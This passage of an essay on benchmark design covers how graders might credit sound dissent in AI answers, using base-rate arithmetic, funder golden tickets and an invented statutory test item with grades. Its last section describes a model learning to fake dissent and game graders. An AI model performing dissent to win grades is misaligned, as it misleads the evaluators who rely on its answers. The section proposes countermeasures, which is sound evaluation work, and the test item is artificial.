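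Even a complete list would show who was right, but not who reasoned well. In 1999 the astronomer Anthony Aguirre suggested that distant supernovae might look faint because of grey dust between the galaxies, rather than because the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The idea was sensible and testable, but observations of more distant supernovae later counted against it. Alfred Wegener was right that the continents move, but geologists pointed out at the time that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them. A test scored by outcomes would give Wegener full marks despite his faulty mechanism, and would give Aguirre no credit for his reasoning.

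## How could a benchmark credit dissent without rewarding error?

When no later outcome has settled a dispute, a benchmark that credits sound dissent has to rely on graders, who will sometimes be fooled. The harm depends on how rare sound dissent is. Suppose 5% of 1,000 dissenting answers are sound, and a grader accepts 80% of the sound answers and 10% of the unsound ones. The grader will accept 40 sound answers and 95 unsound ones, so only about 30% of the accepted answers are sound. Yet this grader judges 895 of the 1,000 answers correctly, which most benchmark builders would consider good.

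A stricter grader raises the share but rejects more sound answers. The last two columns of the table score the results using invented values. A sound research lead adds 30, and testing and discarding an unsound one subtracts 1. For a client, sound advice against the consensus adds 1, and unsound advice subtracts 5.

| Share of sound and unsound answers accepted | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Accepted dissents that are sound | Value as leads | Value as advice |
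|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% | 1,160 | −905 |
| 80% and 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1,105 | −435 |
| 60% and 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 881 | −65 |
| 30% and 0.2% | 15 | 1.9 | 89% | 448 | 5.5 |

The most lenient grader is best for leads, while only the strictest is of any benefit for advice. Accepting a dissent is worthwhile if its chance of being sound is above *C* / (*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain from a sound dissent and *C* is the harm from an unsound one. With these figures, that threshold is 3% for leads and 83% for advice. A benchmark's builder therefore can't set a sensible pass mark without first deciding what people will do with the answers.

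The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme treats proposals as leads. Vingre explains in *Funding high-risk research* that the fund's board first screens anonymous proposals for plausibility, an international jury then decides which are good enough to fund, and a partial lottery chooses among those. The grants are small (€50,000 to €175,000). Citations to the funded work varied more than they did for the fund's ordinary grants, and about a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original aims. That is a low failure rate for high-risk research, but it is self-reported.

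A loose threshold suits ideas that somebody will test next, but published findings need a stricter one because, as Brembs (2019) argues in *Reliable novelty*, novelty without reliability is no longer science.

Requiring two approvals is another way to be strict. If the two graders' errors were independent, both would approve 64% of the sound answers and 1% of the unsound ones, and 77% of the accepted dissents would be sound. Graders who share a blind spot would do much worse. Graders would also only need to screen answers, which reviewers seem to do best. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) examined 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that it filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks the better work.

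### The spread of grades

The easiest change is to publish the spread of the grades beside their mean. This takes almost no work if the benchmark's builder has kept the individual grades, though a spread based on two graders gives little information.

Biomedical scientists seem to value disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader showed 313 NIH grant holders the titles of real proposals with made-up scores from 30 reviewers, and asked them to rank four proposals at a time. Raising a proposal's average score by one standard deviation made a scientist 18 percentage points more likely to choose it. Raising the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. Scientists would give up about 0.1 points of average score for one more unit of variance.

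These weights bring the dissenting answer almost level with the conventional one in the earlier panel, where all ten graders gave the conventional answer 7 and the dissenting answer got four 9.5s and six 4s. The dissenting answer's mean is 6.2 and its variance is about 7.3, so a bonus of 0.1 per unit of variance raises its score to 6.9. Scientists who worked closer to a proposal's topic gave variance more weight. With the weights of someone one standard deviation closer than average, the dissenting answer scores about 7.3, higher than the conventional answer.

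The survey supports this bonus less than the sum suggests, because scientists showed no preference for proposals whose scores fell into two separate clusters, as these do. They also became more cautious when money was short. In a second experiment, 250 scientists each chose four proposals, then had to drop one, and they tended to drop one that had divided its reviewers. Applying the scientists' weights to four sets of review scores would have changed only about 4% to 6% of funding decisions, and applying the specialists' weights would have changed about 10%.

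Carson and colleagues made up the scores, so the disagreement contained no information about the proposals. Their results show what scientists believe about disagreement, not whether disputed projects turn out better.

A different scale can also give enthusiasm more weight. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, describes a review pilot in which each extra point meant double the impact. On that scale, a 7 is worth eight times as much as a 4. The dissenting answer's four 9.5s would bring its average to almost 19 times the value of a 4, more than double the conventional answer's average. Graders who knew about the doubling might have scored differently.

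Both methods would help a contrarian error just as much if it impressed the same four graders. A bonus of 0.1 per unit of variance also means that once a grade is more than five points below the mean, lowering it further raises the answer's total. It seems safer to leave the score alone and re-examine the answer when its grades are widely spread.

### Modelling individual graders

A mean gives every grader the same weight. The alternative is to estimate how each grader behaves and interpret their grades accordingly. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) does this for human grades of AI output, so it is one of the few designs here with direct evidence from AI evaluation.

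Their method assumes that every answer has a true level of quality, *c*, that nobody observes. For grader *r*, it estimates π*ᵣ*(*c*, *y*), the chance that this grader gives mark *y* to an answer whose true level is *c*. If μ(*c*) is how common that level is, then the probability that an answer is at level *c* is proportional to

μ(*c*) × π₁(*c*, *y*₁) × π₂(*c*, *y*₂) × …,

with one π for each grader. The answer's credit is its expected value over the possible levels, so it can receive part of a mark.

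Suppose good and bad answers are equally common. One grader approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and two others each approve 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If the first approves an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is good are 9 × (4/6) × (4/6) = 4 to 1. The answer therefore gets 0.8 of a mark, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing.

A benchmark for dissent needs that result, but getting it depends on knowing that the first grader is the better one. The method starts from the majority's verdicts, uses them to estimate each grader's reliability, recalculates the verdicts and repeats. If the two weaker graders learned the same mistaken rule, their agreement can make the better grader look unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent errors and warn that misusing it could "obscure genuine minority perspectives".

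They also wanted stable rankings, in which the order of the AI systems changes little when some graders drop out. On one set of 960 AI answers, only 16.6% of which got unanimous grades, their method produced more stable rankings than majority voting. On two datasets with more agreement, both methods were perfectly stable, and on a small medical dataset majority voting was slightly more stable. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a benchmark credits sound dissent, since a panel that always marked such dissent down would also produce very stable rankings.

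A builder could reduce the problem by estimating graders' reliability from dissents that experts have already examined closely, instead of from agreement with the panel. Those estimates should be separate from estimates for conventional answers, because a grader who judges ordinary work very well can be very bad at judging unusual work. This takes a lot of grading. The 960 answers had about seven grades each, and even with that many grades per answer, a builder would learn little about how any one person handles rare dissents.

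### Graders from rival schools

Who grades the work can matter more than how a builder combines the grades. In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had both a panel and the applicants assess the same 140 proposals. According to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, the panel selected 11 and the applicants selected 10, but only three proposals were on both lists. Random selection would have put about 0.8 proposals on both, so the groups shared some standards. Still, most of the winning proposals were selected partly because of who read them. Boudreau reaches a similar conclusion from the experiments on peer review, and adds that disagreement about work at the edge of a field need not be noise, since specialists notice different things.

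If a benchmark recruits all its moral philosophers from one tradition, their grades will be consistent, but philosophers from another tradition would dispute them. Recruiting from rival schools makes the dispute visible. This is harder in fields where nearly everyone had the same training. Someone also has to decide which groups count as schools, since a geology panel, for example, doesn't need members who think the Earth is flat.

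A benchmark could ask an argument's opponents whether it needs an answer that they don't already have. This is better than asking them whether the argument is right, because their reply would mostly reflect their opposition. An opponent who claims to have an answer already should give it in a sentence or two, so that other graders can check whether it works. The answer has to be new because an argument can draw replies for other reasons. Scientists wrote many replies to Duesberg's claims about HIV, mainly because he was eminent and the claims were dangerous. Opponents may still be unfair. Carson and colleagues cite an account of grant reviewers who inflated the scores of proposals they liked and marked down the competition.

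The evidence that the choice of reviewers matters comes from research funding. The case for the opponents' question is only an argument.

### Golden tickets

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the panel. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden (2025) set up its Villum Experiment for ideas that a panel seeking consensus might consider too risky or even naive. Under the *Villum Experiment selection process* (Villum Fonden, 2025), three of the panel's 21 members independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each member may also cast one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket or wildcard, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. On Villum Fonden's (2022) review form, comments on the overall score are optional, but a decisive vote requires a comment.

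The US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to test new funding methods with the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) reports that NSF has begun piloting golden tickets. It credits the Danish system with rescuing risky ideas and attracting better reviewers, but gives no figures on how the chosen projects turned out. According to rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, NSF's pilot is private and its results may never be public.

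*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) explains that good evidence will take years to gather even if funders publish everything, because only a few proposals in each round win funding that they would otherwise have missed. Interviews are quicker but less informative. For Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, researchers interviewed 24 winners of Villum Experiment grants, who described mainstream funding as conservative. But the scheme had favoured them, and it also hides applicants' names, so their views are weak evidence about the tickets themselves.

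In the survey, replacing a middling review score with the worst possible one lowered scientists' chance of choosing a proposal by about as much as replacing it with the best possible one raised it. This gives little support to one argument for golden tickets, that a single hostile review can sink a good proposal.

A benchmark needs the limit of one ticket per grader. Suppose 5% of dissents are sound, and any one of ten graders could approve an answer alone. Each grader accepts 80% of sound dissents and 10% of unsound ones, with independent errors. At least one grader would approve nearly every sound dissent, but also 65% of the unsound ones. Only about 7% of the accepted dissents would be sound, compared with 30% for a single grader. With one ticket for a batch of 100 answers, a grader has to pick the best answer instead of approving everything that looks plausible.

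Feliciani also points out that reviewers who use their tickets before the panel's discussion may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway, while those who wait may be afraid to use them after learning that everyone else dislikes the proposal. A benchmark could show graders the other grades without names attached, so that they could avoid wasting tickets while facing less social pressure. Feliciani also suggests asking reviewers to explain why they expect the others to reject the proposal. In a benchmark, that explanation would help the other graders see what they might have missed.

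If a benchmark gives reviewers a golden ticket, which lets one of them champion an answer the others reject, using it should probably trigger a second review rather than earn the answer full marks. Giving full marks when the champion is mistaken would encourage developers to produce more answers like it.

### What to ask of the answer

A builder can also change what the AI system has to submit. For example, the builder could require a dissenting answer to state the consensus view in a way its supporters would accept, and then identify the exact step it rejects. Justice Black's dissent in *Betts* would easily meet this requirement, which resembles a lawyer's duty to disclose contrary authority.

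Graders can make better use of the expert's reference answer by comparing it with the graded answer's account of the consensus, without penalising the graded answer for then disagreeing. This check should remove many dissents that result from a misread file or an invented source. If it removed half of the unsound dissents and 5% of the sound ones, the sound share of the dissents accepted by the original grader would rise from 30% to 44%.

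Requiring authors to state which accepted claim they deny can't stop a well-informed contrarian, who already knows the consensus. It can also be awkward for work that reframes a question. Thomson's essay on abortion, for example, would not fit, so authors should also be allowed to answer that they are changing the question.

A benchmark must also collect several answers to the same prompt, as NoveltyBench does, so that a dissent the model rarely gives has a chance to appear. However, human grading costs five times as much for five answers as for one. Counting only the best answer would also overstate the model's ability. If 5% of a model's dissents are sound, ten independent attempts will include at least one sound dissent 40% of the time, which would make the model's success rate look eight times higher than it is.

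The model could instead choose one answer to put forward, as a lawyer with several drafts would have to. Or it could give each answer a probability of surviving expert review, and a proper scoring rule would grade those probabilities. A model that put 90% on every bold idea would score badly, even if some of the ideas were excellent.

### One test item from start to finish

This item and its grades are invented. Under section 2 of a state's Dog Act, the owner of a dog must pay for any injury it causes. Under section 3, "owner" includes a person who has had the dog for the past seven days. Under section 6, if a dog has more than one owner, they share the cost equally. A family leaves its dog at a kennel for ten days, and on the last day the dog bites a visitor. The task is to argue for the best reading of the Act on who must pay.

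Most of the state's lawyers think that only the kennel must pay, because section 3 transfers ownership to whoever has had the dog for a week. They also rely on decisions by three trial courts that held a dog's keeper liable, and they add that the kennel was in the best position to prevent the bite.

The sound dissent is that the kennel and the family must both pay, because the word "includes" adds people to the ordinary meaning of "owner" without taking anyone out. In all three decisions, the previous owner had died or given the dog away, so no court has had to decide whether a dog can have two owners under section 3. This is a serious argument, though it may not persuade a judge, who could think the legislature wanted only the person in control of the dog to pay.

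The contrarian error reaches the same conclusion with a different, circular argument. The argument is that the Act must treat the family and the kennel as joint owners because section 6 makes owners share the cost. But section 6 applies only if there is more than one owner, which is the question in dispute. The two dissents otherwise match, including in length, tone and confidence, and both begin with a fair account of the usual reading.

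Six lawyers grade all three answers out of 10. The two who already doubted the usual reading like both dissents, and the other four dislike them.

| | Conventional answer | Sound dissent | Contrarian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 9, 9, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 9, 9, 5, 5, 4, 4 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| States the usual reading fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
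| Opponent thinks it needs a new answer | Not asked | Yes | No |
| Grades after second review | Unchanged | 9, 9, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Final mean | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

When the grades are averaged, the conventional answer scores highest, and the mistaken dissent scores slightly higher than the sound one. Neither the spread of the grades nor checking whether an answer states the usual reading fairly distinguishes the two dissents. A golden ticket might not either, because the two sympathetic lawyers gave both dissents a 9.

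Under the combined design, both dissents go to a second review because their grades are widely spread. Two more lawyers, one who accepts the usual reading and one who doubts it, must each name the weakest step in each argument. The reviewer who accepts the usual reading reports that the sound dissent needs a new answer, because supporters of that reading have never explained why section 3 contains "includes" instead of "means". Both reviewers report that the mistaken dissent's use of section 6 is circular. The six graders read the reports and may change their grades, but only for reasons that concern the argument. The four who accept the usual reading can raise the sound dissent's grade without changing their minds about who should pay.

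The improvement comes almost entirely from the reviewers spotting the circular step. If both had missed it, the erroneous answer might also have finished with 7.5. The other parts of the design only determine which answers get this slower reading. The three answers need 34 gradings, reports and regradings instead of 18. The design also examines dissents more closely than conventional answers, so a builder should send some randomly chosen conventional answers to second review too. Otherwise a model could learn that bad reasoning goes unpenalized as long as the conclusion is popular.

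Only some parts of the procedure have been tried on AI. Researchers have modelled individual graders of AI output, collected several answers per prompt and, with LMCA, scored arguments separately from conclusions. The evidence on golden tickets and on weighing the mean against the spread comes from research proposals written by humans. The combined procedure is only a sketch, and its grades illustrate how it is meant to work but don't measure how well it would.

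### Matched errors and performed dissent

A model trained to score well on such a benchmark could learn to fake dissent. It would summarise the consensus politely, announce a disagreement and defend it with whatever seemed to impress graders. There is good reason to expect this, because AI reviewers have already given papers higher scores after changes to wording alone.

Matched errors test whether graders can tell a sound dissent from a flawed one. A grader who rewards boldness, a careful tone or an unpopular conclusion has no basis for preferring the sound dissent to its matched error, and will choose correctly only about half the time. LMCA's two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument are a very small test of this kind, and Claude Opus 4 failed it. Experts could make more pairs by taking a sound dissent and introducing an error into a single step. They should keep the length the same, because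 length had a large effect on the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Other experts, without knowing which version is which, should confirm that the altered version is flawed and the original is not.

These pairs also provide the acceptance rates that the base-rate calculation needs, but accurate rates require many pairs. If a grader accepts 10 of 100 matched errors, its true rate of accepting such errors could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. If 5% of dissents are sound and the grader accepts 80% of those, the share of accepted dissents that are sound could be anywhere from about 21% to 51% across that range.

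Matched errors test the graders, but the benchmark also needs questions on which the consensus is plainly right, to test whether the model is dissenting for show. Easy questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, won't do, because a model could pass them by learning to dissent only when a question looks controversial. A better question would change the dog case so that section 3 read "means" instead of "includes". Only the kennel would then be an owner, and the usual reading would be correct. If a model still argued for shared liability, that would show its argument didn't depend on the statute's wording.

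Suppose one model dissents on 70% of questions where there is a good case for dissent and on 5% of the altered versions, while a second dissents on 95% and 90%. A benchmark without the altered versions would score the second model higher. The difference between the two rates is 65 points for the first model and 5 for the second, which disagrees almost regardless of what the statute says. The builder could also ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint that the graders admire originality. A model whose legal opinions change with the hint is probably responding to the graders.

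A model may eventually learn to avoid the particular flaws that experts plant and make others that nobody thought of. The builder therefore has to keep the test items secret and replace them regularly. The best replacements are likely to come from the model's own work. When experts find a flaw in a dissent that earlier graders accepted, they have an error known to fool people. If they can repair the broken step, the flawed and repaired versions make a new pair.
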